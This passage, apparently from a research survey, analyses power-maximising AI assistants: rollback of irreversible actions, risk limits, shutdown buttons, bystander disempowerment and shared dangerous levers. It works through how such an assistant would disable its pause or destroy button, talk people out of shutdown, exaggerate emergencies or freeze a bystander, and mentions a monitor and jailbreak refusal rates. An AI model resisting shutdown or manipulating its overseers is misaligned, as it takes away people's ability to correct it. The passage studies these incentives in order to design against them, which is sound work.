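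*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) draws a similar conclusion about language-model agents that do tasks such as booking travel. Some actions can be undone exactly, some can be remedied at a cost such as a cancellation fee, and some can be neither undone nor remedied. Better planning cannot reverse a payment that has already settled. Zhai and colleagues argue that the only way to reduce such costs is to change the tools, for example by making actions reversible by default or postponing irreversible steps.

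In a version of the control room where the lever deletes the plant's control software, the assistant could install a backup that lets the operator restore any setting at the next step. When trajectories are counted over ten steps, unlocking the lever adds 1.70 bits with the backup, as much as a ninth fan speed, compared with 0.19 bits without it. The backup also reduces the undiscounted reachability penalty for a pull from 0.89 to zero, so even the worst-case penalty is no reason to keep the lever locked. But an assistant with a one-step horizon would gain nothing from installing the backup, because it matters only after a pull.

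Several systems give software agents this protection. *POLAR* (2026) describes one, SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step of a job and runs these actions in reverse order if the job fails. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's surroundings and its working context together, while keeping a record of earlier attempts. Restoring only the surroundings could leave the agent relying on claims that are no longer true, a problem that *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) also identifies. However, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, ranks rollback as the rarest capability it examined, and reversing outside effects such as payments as rarer still.

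An undo function may also restore less than people expect. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. They classified 536 tools that agents can use, of which 203 change something. In their draft labels, only 31 tools allowed exact restoration. When Sufi reviewed a sample that included all 31, with suggestions from an AI system, he placed only two tools in that class. His review suggests that even 31 was too high, though it was not an independent check.

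Their experiments also showed that restoring a backup can do new damage. If a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the old copy erased the colleague's work. Merging the versions preserved both sets of changes when they affected different paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. Operators may also take less care if they wrongly believe they can undo an action. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an interface that previews what a rollback would restore and clearly marks what it cannot.

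Some people, such as an archivist with a legal duty to destroy records, need to delete things permanently, and a backup kept forever would prevent this. A staged deletion can meet that need and still leave time to recover from errors. The records disappear from use at once, but the archivist can restore them for 30 days in case someone notices a mistake, such as choosing the wrong folder. The system then erases them.

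## Safety limits, and the button that shuts the AI down

No backup can restore a destroyed plant, so for some levers designers have to decide how much risk of disaster to accept in return for the operator's extra power. They can assign a penalty to disaster and let the assistant weigh that penalty against bits of power, limit the probability of disaster, or rank safety strictly above power.

### A price, a limit and a ranking

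Suppose one assistant looks after 50 separate control rooms, each with eight settings and a locked lever. Unlocking one lever adds 0.17 bits to the operators' total power and 0.01 percentage points to the chance that a plant is destroyed this year.

With a penalty of *λ* bits for disaster, the assistant maximises total power minus *λ* times the probability of disaster. Unlocking a lever adds 0.17 bits of power and 0.0001 to the probability of disaster, so it is worthwhile if *λ* is below about 1,700 bits. This threshold is the same for every lever, so the assistant unlocks either all 50 or none, and no penalty reliably makes it unlock ten.

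Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a similar result for a problem in which every penalty coefficient makes the solution either ignore a requirement or satisfy it far more strictly than necessary. They also describe finding a workable coefficient by trial and error, which took seven training runs for a neural network that had to have at least half its parameters set to zero. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, adds that the coefficients often have to be large and specific to the problem, and can make behaviour too cautious.

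With a limit, the assistant solves a constrained decision process:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{power}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_\pi(\text{disaster})\le\delta$$

where *π* is the assistant's plan and *δ* is the highest probability of disaster the designers allow. If *δ* is 0.1 per cent, the assistant unlocks ten levers. An eleventh would break the limit, and stopping at nine would give up 0.17 bits for nothing. A strict ranking compares plans by their probability of disaster and considers power only when that probability is equal, so the assistant unlocks none.

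| Rule | Levers unlocked | Power gained (bits) | Chance of disaster added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 1,500 bits | 50 | 8.5 | 0.5% |
| Price of 2,000 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit of 0.1% | 10 | 1.7 | 0.1% |
| Strict ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maximiser will use all the risk it is allowed, because leaving some unused would mean giving up power. Designers should therefore set the limit at a risk they are content to run all the time. Safety improvements don't necessarily make the operators safer. If better training halves the risk from each unlocked lever, the assistant unlocks 20 levers instead of 10, and the total risk stays at 0.1 per cent.

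Errors in the assistant's estimates push the real risk above the limit. Suppose each lever really adds 0.01 percentage points of risk, but the assistant's estimates are equally likely to be half or double that. If it picks 20 levers that it rates at 0.005, it calculates a total risk of 0.1 per cent when the true total is 0.2 per cent.

Strict ranking avoids this, but when it applies to probabilities, power hardly ever affects the choice, because two plans almost never carry exactly the same risk. The assistant would switch off the fans if their motors had a one-in-a-trillion chance of starting a fire. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which favours strict rankings, gives the example of a robot that is told to take the car and fetch a coffee but may refuse because a higher-ranked rule forbids killing.

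A ranking is more practical when it applies to rules that the assistant either keeps or breaks, such as "do not unlock any lever on this list". Many plans keep such a rule equally well, which leaves power to decide between them. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds a ranking of this kind from ordinary weights:

$$U=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\alpha_iU_i,\qquad \alpha_1>\alpha_2>\alpha_3>\alpha_4>\alpha_5>0$$

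The five parts are deference to the human, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. An assistant that waits for the human's decision scores +1 for deference, and one that acts without waiting scores −1. Every breach therefore lowers the score by the same amount, and since the task reward has a maximum, a large enough weight on deference always outweighs it. The probability of a disaster can be arbitrarily small, so no finite weight on disaster guarantees that the expected penalty will outweigh the task reward. Even with a penalty of a million bits for disaster, an assistant would accept a one-in-ten-million chance of it to gain 0.17 bits, because the expected penalty is only 0.1 bits.

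A yes-or-no rule seems best for levers that designers can name in advance. A limit suits the much larger number of controls that carry some small risk, provided the designers say exactly what the limit covers.

### What the limit covers

A limit of "0.1 per cent chance of disaster" leaves open what counts as a disaster and whose actions count. If disaster means only the destruction of the plant, the limit allows the assistant to hand over a control that permanently jams the fans. If the limit covers only the assistant's own actions, it never applies to the lever, because the operator pulls it. The limit therefore has to cover what people do with the controls they receive, so the estimated chance of disaster depends on the assistant's model of human behaviour.

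Designers also have to decide whether a safety limit should count existing risks. If the plant has a 0.2 per cent chance of burning down this year whatever the assistant does, no plan can meet a limit of 0.1 per cent on total risk. A limit on added risk avoids this problem, but it doesn't require the assistant to fix a boiler that was already faulty.

The period a safety limit covers matters as much as its percentage. A limit of 0.1 per cent that resets each day permits a 31 per cent chance of disaster over a year. A limit that runs until Friday allows the assistant to give someone a passcode on Thursday and ignore what they do with it the following week. If the 0.1 per cent limit covers 1,000 days in total, a single lever can use it up when the operator has a one-in-a-million chance of pulling it on any day, a rate too low for anyone to confirm by watching one operator.

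A safety limit can be set on human power itself. Heitzig and Potham mention a rule that long-term human power must never fall, but point out that it might be impossible to satisfy. If the fans are wearing out and nobody can replace them, the operator loses options whatever the assistant does.

In an appendix, they suggest using power as a limit on an assistant that otherwise helps its current user with their goals. An action is allowed if its expected long-term result is at least as good as keeping people's present power forever:

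$$\mathbb{E}\left[-2^{-L(s')}\right]\ \ge\ \frac{-2^{-\eta P(s)}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

Here *P* is present power, *L* is long-term power, *s′* is the state after the action, *η* is the aversion to inequality over time and *γᵣ* is the assistant's discount.

This version can also become impossible to satisfy. With a discount of 0.99 and the earlier setting in which the two inequality parameters multiply to 1, the assistant may unlock the lever for an operator who would pull it less than about once in 6,200 periods. After that, the operator has 3.17 bits, and the rule requires a future as good as 3.17 bits forever. The assistant then has no permitted action left, because the operator might pull the lever if it stays unlocked and would return to 3 bits if it is locked again.

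Comparing every action with the operator's original 3 bits would solve this problem. The worn-out fans would still break the limit, so the designers also need to say what the assistant should do when every action is forbidden, such as choosing the smallest breach or asking a person.

### Who may lift the limit

Someone will eventually want to exceed the limit. There may be an emergency at the eleventh control room, like the fire near the fuel store, or the designers may have set the limit too low.

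Suppose the plants' owners create an override that unlocks every lever. If ten are already unlocked, the override gives the operators another 40 and is worth 6.8 bits, as much as 40 separate levers. An assistant with an unqualified power objective has a strong reason to give the operators the override and to remove any approval procedure that slows its use. If nobody can override the limit, the assistant has no such incentive, but people lose control over a decision that may turn out to be wrong.

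A partial solution is to make the limit also count disasters that happen after someone lifts it. The assistant could then give the override only to people who would hardly ever misuse it. This again relies on the assistant's estimate of their behaviour, and the 6.8 bits would be an incentive to underestimate misuse.

It seems safer for the owners to hold the override themselves and for the assistant to have no way of handing it over. The power score should also not count levers that the override opens. Otherwise, even an assistant that could not hand over the override could gain by exaggerating a fire so that the owners use it.

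Using a penalty instead of a limit can make it harder to notice when a safeguard is relaxed. In the example, raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent would let the assistant unlock all 50 levers, and someone would have to defend the new figure. Lowering the penalty from 2,000 bits to 1,500 would also let the assistant unlock them all, but Ramirez and colleagues warn that such a change can pass for routine tuning.

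With language models, the developer usually decides which limits a user can lift. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that system-level instructions expressing moral principles should rank strictly above a user's instructions, but it also notes that someone still has to interpret words like "harmless" in each case.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, describes a safeguard that can leave the final decision with some users but not others. A monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may then ask the user to review the action and decide whether to continue. When software uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task simply stops.

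The model is meant to refuse to help with prohibited cyberattacks, whatever the user says. OpenAI applies a broader set of refusals to accounts it considers higher risk, so users' freedom depends partly on who they are. The model can still sometimes be tricked into giving forbidden help. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses separate classifiers and account monitoring as further protection.

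### A lever for a vetted group

Astra's cyber functions are a real example of a lever that can be useful or dangerous, depending on who uses it. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model to receive that rating. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This ability can help a company repair its own systems or help a criminal break into someone else's.

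OpenAI decided to give access for advanced security work first to a small group of testers, then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else gets the model with those functions restricted. A spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2026) said the aim was to help companies prevent attacks without empowering attackers. Even the ordinary version went first to selected organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days.

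Vetting uses evidence about particular people instead of a guess about the average person. It reduces human power somewhat, because many unvetted users would do useful work. OpenAI expects its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants.

The size of the group matters as well as its trustworthiness. If each vetted user has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in a year, a limit of 0.1 per cent allows about 1,000 users. Extending access to a million equally trustworthy people would raise the chance of at least one disaster that year to 63 per cent. Nobody rewards Astra for widening access, but OpenAI has a financial reason to widen it. Fortune reports that the company regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

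Vetting also prevents the model from deciding who gets access. This matters most if the model would refuse access to everyone. For example, an assistant that maximises human power may refuse to let anyone use the control that destroys it.

### The pause button and the destroy button

People should be able to shut down an AI system that misbehaves. But a shutdown button is also a lever, and its effect is irreversible if it destroys the system. An assistant that has learned to withhold irreversible levers may therefore withhold the button.

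Heitzig and Potham analyse the problem in a proposition about a robot with two buttons. The robot can enable only the pause button, enable both the pause and destroy buttons, or disable both. The person can reach *y* goals while the robot is active and a smaller number, *x*, without its help. Each enabled button adds one goal the person can reach, because the person might want the robot paused or destroyed.

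In every period when the buttons work, the robot expects the person to pause it with probability *p* and destroy it with probability *q*. A paused robot can be active again in the next period, but a destroyed one never returns. The robot always makes the choice it calculates to be best.

With the same inequality setting as before, each period costs one divided by the number of goals within reach. With a discount of *γ*, the total costs of the three choices are

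$$W_{\text{neither}}=\frac{1/y}{1-\gamma}$$

$$W_{\text{pause}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{1-\gamma p}{y+1}+\frac{\gamma p}{x+1}\right]$$

$$W_{\text{both}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-q)}\left[\frac{1-\gamma p}{y+2}+\frac{\gamma p}{x+2}+\frac{\gamma q}{(1-\gamma)\,x}\right]$$

and the robot chooses the lowest. The last term in the third formula is the cost of going without the robot forever.

In the numerical example, *y* is 100, *x* is 90 and *γ* is 0.99. If the person pauses the robot in one period out of 100 and would destroy it equally often, the robot's loss is 1.000 with both buttons disabled, 0.991 with only the pause button enabled, and 1.046 with both enabled. The robot therefore enables only the pause button. If the person would destroy it only once in 10,000 periods, the loss with both enabled is 0.983, so the robot enables both.

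Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will enable only the pause button for most combinations of the parameters. It disables both if *p*, *q* or the difference between *y* and *x* is too large. Comparing the first two formulas shows that a working pause button is better than none when

$$p<\frac{x+1}{\gamma\,y\,(y-x)}$$

The table shows how often the person could use each button before the robot disabled it. In every row, the person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help. The last column is for a person who pauses the robot once in 1,000 periods.

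| Goals without the robot | Pause button works if used less than | Destroy button works if used less than |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Once in 11 periods | Once in 1,200 periods |
| 50 | Once in 97 periods | Once in 10,300 periods |
| 10 | Once in 810 periods | Once in 85,000 periods |

The more useful the robot is, the stronger its incentive to avoid being switched off. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, the robot disables both buttons only when the person could reach about one goal without it, assuming the person would use each button once in 100 periods. Under the formulas in the 2026 version, that threshold is about 49 goals. A robot that slightly more than doubles what a person can do, which is about 1 bit of extra power, would therefore disable its pause button if the person paused it in one period out of 100. "Usually" fairly describes a moderately helpful robot, but the systems people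 depend on most are the ones they would most want to be able to pause.

The calculation is the same as for the control-room lever, so the robot enables the destroy button only for someone who will hardly ever press it. The 2025 paper applies the same reasoning to a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. A person with 100 goals within reach would receive the pill only if their chance of taking it was below about one in a million per period. The formula treats losing the robot the same way as losing the person's own abilities, and it has no term for why the person makes the choice.

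### Possible exemptions for the off switch

In the proposition, an active robot always helps the person, so destroying it is always a loss. But people usually want an off switch in case the robot is doing harm. Suppose a malfunctioning robot leaves the person with only 50 goals, and would keep doing so unless someone destroyed it. Destroying it returns the person to 90 goals. By the same formula, the person gains eight times as much per period from this as they lose by destroying a helpful robot. Pressing the button would therefore be worthwhile on average if more than one in nine presses were justified.

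An assistant that accounted for its own possible failure could therefore have a reason to enable the destroy button. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a small rate of permanent corruption to the robot's world model, so that it plans for a later version of itself that would try to reduce human power. They don't work out how this would affect the two buttons.

The robot can disable the destroy button again in any period when the person does not press it, and a corrupted robot would do so. The robot would therefore have to make the button permanent while it was still working properly, and it would need a roughly accurate estimate of its own chance of failure. A robot trained to score highly may underestimate that chance, just as it may underestimate how often people pull levers.

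Strict ranking does not rely on the robot's opinion of itself. The five criteria that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015 for a corrigible agent, meaning one that lets people correct it, require it to:

- shut down when asked
- leave people free to press the button
- avoid pressing the button itself or causing someone else to press it
- build only successors that also obey shutdown commands
- otherwise pursue its ordinary goal

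Nayebi proves that no single reward added up over time can meet all five requirements in every possible world, if those worlds include a shutdown action, a way to tamper with the reward, and catastrophes that the reward wrongly scores as good. He therefore ranks deference and access to the off switch separately, above low impact and the task.

The order matters. If preventing disasters came first, a fire-prevention assistant would have a reason to disable its off switch, because a fire would be slightly more likely if the assistant were shut down. Putting low impact first would cause the same problem, since losing a useful assistant changes what people can achieve. With Nayebi's order and large enough gaps between the weights, every optimal assistant in a one-round game waits for the human and leaves the switch working. He extends the result to learned versions of the five scores, where his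 bound on the probability of failure grows with the learning error.

Nayebi shows that an assistant can meet the shutdown criteria in the one-round game and still do more harm than good. To prove a benefit, he has to assume that the human switches the assistant off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutting down at once would do no harm on average. The button does not protect people from the results of pressing it by accident or failing to notice that something is wrong.

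Keeping a copy of the system would make mistakes less harmful. If the button deletes the running program but an engineer can restore the copy, pressing it is more like a long pause, which the robot in the proposition is far more willing to tolerate. This would be enough for most faults, but not for a system so dangerous that nobody should ever be able to run it again. The pause button also stops working when people rely heavily on the robot.

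Designers could also put the shutdown button somewhere the assistant can't reach. This is sensible whatever the objective, but an assistant that expects to lose points when someone presses the button still has a reason to talk people out of it. The scoring would need to change as well, for example by not counting any power people lose or keep through their decision about the button.

An exemption also has to be narrow, covering only a switch that stops the assistant and does nothing else. If the assistant's computers are inside the plant, pulling the control-room lever shuts down the assistant along with everything else, so a rule guaranteeing people access to every control that stops the AI would unlock the lever. If the assistant also runs the plant's cooling, the designers need a backup that takes over when someone presses the switch.

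## Levers that affect other people

Destroying the plant removes the operator's eight ventilation settings, and an assistant that looks ahead can count that loss. Another lever might permanently cut off the air supply to the building next door but leave the operator's own settings working. The operator's empowerment depends only on the operator's actions and the states they lead to, so it doesn't include the neighbours' loss. Unlocking this lever raises the score from 3 bits to 3.17, and pulling it only returns the score to 3. An assistant that adds up the operator's future power would therefore unlock the lever even for someone certain to pull it, so a longer horizon doesn't help in this case.

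### A blocked hallway

An assistant can disempower a bystander without anyone intending harm. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built Disempower-Grid, a set of grid worlds that each contain a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk towards separate goals, and a new goal appears when they reach one. Boxes block their way, and the assistant can move them. It does not know either person's goal, and its training rewards only the user's empowerment.

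To measure what happens to the bystander, the researchers compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, in the same world:

$$D_B=J_B(\text{reference})-J_B(\text{trained})$$

Here *J_B* is the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over an episode, with later steps counting for less. If *D_B* is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander. To estimate empowerment, the program simulates each of the bystander's possible first moves many times, lets everyone move at random afterwards, and calculates how much the bystander's final position depends on the first move.

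The trained assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated worlds, depending on its abilities and its objective. The rate varied greatly between objectives even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage. These rates describe the grids and are weak evidence about offices or hospitals. The program that generates the layouts traps the user behind boxes and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path, which leaves a lot of room for the user to gain power and the bystander to lose it.

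In one hand-designed layout, the assistant pushes a box to the right, which frees the user but shuts the bystander in a hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. It leaves the box there because its objective gives it no reason to pull the box back. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less but disempowered the bystander about as much. The bystander also lost empowerment when the assistant had no body and could move any box in the grid.

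In another version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps. It learned to do so more and more often during training, although its only reward was the user's empowerment. Shah and colleagues give a formula that suggests why. When several people act on the same system, each person's actions are noise in everyone else's channel. For a single dial, this changes the capacity to

$$C=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{g^2P}{N+h^2Q}\right)$$

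where *Q* is the power of a colleague's actions and *h* is how strongly they affect the reading the operator is trying to control. The other symbols have the same meaning as before. Suppose the operator's signal has a power of 100, the gauge noise is 1, and the colleague's adjustments add another 9. The operator has 1.73 bits. If the assistant locks the colleague's panel, the operator has 3.33. The assistant gains 1.60 bits from this, more than nine times what it gains by unlocking the lever.

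Shah and colleagues saw a physical form of the same conflict in simulations of two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon. When each pendulum's motor maximised its own empowerment and one motor was much stronger, the stronger one tended to hold its pendulum upright and restrain the other through the tendon. In a simulated flock of 100, 99 members acted to increase the empowerment of one leader. The leader flew against the flock, while the followers all turned the same way and gave up their own freedom of direction. An assistant that serves one person in a crowd has the same objective as those followers.

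### Adding people together

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 variations of the hallway layout. An assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which kept the assistant from pushing the box there. When the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained empowerment in about half of the 106 layouts and had no significant change in the rest. The gains were only about 2 per cent over the bystander's empowerment with a random assistant.

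As a result, the user reached fewer goals than with an assistant that ignored the bystander, while the bystander reached more. Yang and colleagues leave open whether that is a defect. A person who buys an assistant may think so, but the user's advantage with the other assistant came partly from shutting the bystander in a hallway. Yang and colleagues also point out that the sum is harder to compute with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do.

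Another weakness of a sum is that one person's gain can outweigh many people's losses. Suppose ten residents each have an on-off switch for their own heater, which gives them 1 bit each, and the operator has the usual 3 bits. The assistant can disconnect all ten heaters and use the wiring to connect eleven signal lamps to the operator's panel. The residents lose their heat and 10 bits, but the operator gains 11, so the total rises from 13 bits to 14.

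Heitzig and Potham replace the sum with a total that gives more weight to people who have little power:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

Here *I_h* is person *h*'s goal-attainment power in bits, and *ξ* sets the aversion to inequality. Each person adds a term to the sum, and a lower sum means a higher total. With *ξ* at 1, a person with no power adds 1, a person with 1 bit adds ½, and a person with 3 bits adds ⅛. In the heater example, with the same numbers of bits, the ten residents' terms together rise from 5 to 10. The operator's term starts at only ⅛, so no number of lamps could offset that rise.

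Their corollary makes the protection exact. Taking away someone's last bit raises that person's cost from 2^(−*ξ*) to 1. Another person who starts with 1 bit can lower the sum by less than 2^(−*ξ*), however powerful they become. Gains to *k* such people therefore cannot make up for the loss if

$$k\le 2^{\xi}-1$$

With *ξ* at 1, this protects a person's last bit against gains to one other person. With *ξ* at 2, it protects against gains to three other people, and with *ξ* at 10, against gains to 1,023.

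Beyond that number, the assistant may make the trade. With *ξ* at 1, it would take away one person's only choice if this raised two others from 1 bit to more than 2. Protecting a person's last bit against gains to a million others requires a *ξ* of about 20. But even with *ξ* at 10, the assistant would cut 68 people from eight options to four just to give someone with 1 bit another hundredth of a bit. Heitzig and Potham accept that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it on the grounds that every individual has some minimal rights. This defence is more convincing in the heaters case than for such a small gain.

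The total also depends on who is counted. Each person contributes a negative amount, so if designers removed people from the sum when they died, a lever that killed ten residents would raise the total. To prevent this, the dead have to stay in the calculation with zero power. Heitzig and Potham use a fixed population and warn that population ethics and the question of who counts as human will probably cause difficulties in very large settings.

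### The means to harm others

Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to be even less willing to give someone the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves, because it is averse to inequality, but they don't prove this. Four levers in the control room can be used to check it. Each lever adds one outcome for the operator and works only once. Each neighbour has eight settings of their own. The table shows how rarely the operator would have to pull each lever for the assistant to unlock it, with a discount of 0.99 and both inequality parameters at 1.

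| What the lever does | Operator's power only | Plain sum over people | Inequality-averse total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the operator's own settings | Once in 1,750 periods | Once in 1,750 | Once in 6,200 |
| Ends one neighbour's settings | Any rate | Once in 1,750 | Once in 6,200 |
| Gives one neighbour's settings to the operator | Any rate | Any rate | Once in 5,500 |
| Ends 20 neighbours' settings | Any rate | Once in 35,000 | Once in 125,000 |

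The first two rows do not support the expectation. If the neighbour has as much power as the operator, the inequality-averse assistant is equally cautious about both levers, because it gives the same loss equal weight whoever suffers it. The expectation holds when a lever can hurt many people at once, although an assistant that maximizes a plain sum also becomes more cautious in that case.

Aversion to inequality matters most in the third row, where the lever might be a password to someone else's bank account. Theft leaves a plain sum unchanged, since the operator gains the 3 bits the neighbour loses, but it lowers the inequality-averse total nearly as much as destroying the settings does.

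The thresholds also assume that the assistant can predict each pull rate equally well. People usually try to avoid hurting themselves, so accidents are the main concern with the first lever. The operator of the third lever may have a motive to pull it, so a rate estimated from accidents would be far too low.

### Two keys

Banks and armed forces often require two people to act together to do anything dangerous. Suppose a lever is the only control on a panel and two operators each hold a key. The panel can be set up so that either key works the lever, or so that both operators have to turn their keys. The table gives one operator's empowerment over the lever, which depends on how often the colleague turns the other key.

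| Colleague turns their key | Either key is enough (bits) | Both keys needed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 0 |
| One time in 100 | 0.96 | 0.005 |
| Half the time | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Under the two-key rule, an operator whose colleague never turns their key has no control, but the two operators acting together still have 1 bit of control. A score that adds up each individual's control counts the rule as a loss of 2 bits. An assistant maximizing that score would make each operator a copy of the other's key.

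An operator can always stop a colleague from pulling the lever under the two-key rule, but not under the other arrangement. The bottom row shows that the score can reflect this difference, but the veto scores highly only if the colleague is likely to pull. A sensible employer would not give a key to someone who pulled the lever half the time, so the measure gives a veto almost no value when the key holders are trustworthy.

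Requiring both operators to turn their keys protects against rare mistakes. If each operator wrongly turns a key once in 1,000 days, and their mistakes are independent, the lever moves by mistake about once in 500 days when either key is enough and once in a million days when both are needed. A false fire alarm that both operators believe would remove most of that advantage.

In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention that designers could also measure a group's power by how well its members could reach collective goals together. The pair would then score 1 bit under both arrangements, so adding a second key would not lower the group's score. It would still lower the individual scores, with no gain to offset the loss, so the assistant would still prefer separate keys. Twenty people can also form more than a million groups, and someone has to decide what counts as a collective goal when the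 members disagree. Group scores would more accurately measure what people can do together, but designers would still need to protect the two-key rule with a fixed limit that the assistant may not cross.

### A thousand holders

As with Astra's vetted users, a small risk per person adds up when many people hold the same lever. If each of *n* holders has an independent chance *p* of using it in a year, the chance that at least one does is

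$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the combined yearly risk is 1 per cent for ten holders, 9.5 per cent for 100 and 63 per cent for 1,000. To keep the risk for 1,000 holders below 1 per cent, *p* would have to be about 100 times lower. If 1,000 separate assistants each serve one person, each assistant sees only its own user's 0.1 per cent risk, not the combined 63 per cent.

A two-key rule helps only if the holders cannot choose their partners. With 500 fixed pairs, the chance that both members of some pair want to use the lever in the same year is about 0.05 per cent. If any two of the 1,000 holders can join forces, the chance that at least two want to use it in the same year is 26 per cent, although they would still have to find each other.

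In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers what happens when technology gives almost everyone access to such levers. One of his examples is do-it-yourself biology tools that let anybody with basic training kill millions of people. He calls a world vulnerable if, at some level of technology, civilisation would almost certainly be devastated unless preventive policing and global governance were far more extensive than they are today. An assistant that raised each person's power separately could help bring about such a world, because it would give the biology tools to many users, even if each of them was careful.

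In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson notes that Bostrom does not claim our world is vulnerable, and doubts the popular view that it is becoming so. He has seen no data series showing that small groups have become able to do more damage with guns, germs, computer hacking or other familiar threats. His doubt about hacking predates models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber functions OpenAI restricts, although a developer's own rating is not the long-run evidence he asks for. He also warns that policies designed around extreme and unlikely cases tend to be bad. This is a good reason not to treat every new tool as a potential catastrophe. It has less force against restricting a control whose effects people already understand, because the 63 per cent figure depends only on the number of holders and the rate of use.

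A lever that several people hold may be used too often even if they are all careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, and each member wants only the common good. If each acts on their own judgement, the action will be taken more often than is best, because only one member needs to overestimate its benefits.

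Suppose ten well-intentioned operators can each pull a lever that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that pulling it would help. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them pulls it is about 40 per cent. With 20 operators, it is about 64 per cent. Vetting operators for good intentions does not change these figures, because they all mean well already.

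The same arithmetic applies to the assistants that decide whether to unlock a lever. If 20 assistants with different training each estimate how the operator will behave, the most optimistic one determines whether the lever is unlocked. Copies of a single model would tend to make the same mistakes, so adding copies would raise the risk less than adding differently trained assistants would. For the same reason, agreement among copies would be poor evidence that unlocking is safe.

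Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone, and consider three ways to implement it. For example, if six of the ten operators had to vote to pull the lever, they would pull it wrongly about three times in a million. Requiring all ten votes would make a wrongful pull rarer still, but the operators would also be more likely to leave the lever alone in a real emergency. If each operator recognised the emergency 95 per cent of the time, all ten would agree only 60 per cent of the time. The right number of required votes therefore depends on how much worse it is to pull the lever wrongly than to leave it alone wrongly.

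### Who keeps the lever

Taking a lever away from 990 of its 1,000 holders lowers the chance of an accident, but it gives the remaining ten an advantage over everyone else. If the lever controls a town's air supply, those ten can make demands without pulling it. The policing Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need raises the same problem on a larger scale, since a government that can watch everyone for signs of a home-made plague can also watch its opponents.

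Heitzig and Potham's total may miss this kind of power. If the assistant predicts that the ten holders will never pull the lever, it counts no loss of air for the townspeople. The total then falls only if the assistant's model of human behavior includes what people give up under threat. The total also doesn't reflect how powerful the most powerful people are, because the formula is designed so that adding a person with unlimited power leaves the total unchanged. Heitzig and Potham say they have not investigated how people can affect one another's power, and they call for game theory and experiments to study it. Until someone does that work, the total is a better guide to the damage from pulling a lever than to the influence the lever gives its holder.

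Power over dangerous levers is most concentrated when the assistant withholds all of them from every person but can use them itself. This keeps the levers from careless people but leaves the assistant as the only holder. The total counts only human power, so it does not directly penalize this. Heitzig and Potham expect that their assistant might inadvertently gain more power for itself than for the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it can understand.

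The objection to concentrating control is strongest when the few holders share the same interests, and weaker when control is divided among people who would stop one another. Heitzig and Potham's total generally favours splitting money equally between two people. A lever can't be split like money, but a two-key rule divides control over it without creating a second way to pull it. If a resident of the neighbouring building holds one key to its air supply, the operator cannot cut off the air without that resident's agreement. The drawback is that if a fire starts while the resident is away, the operator may be unable to stop the fans from feeding it.
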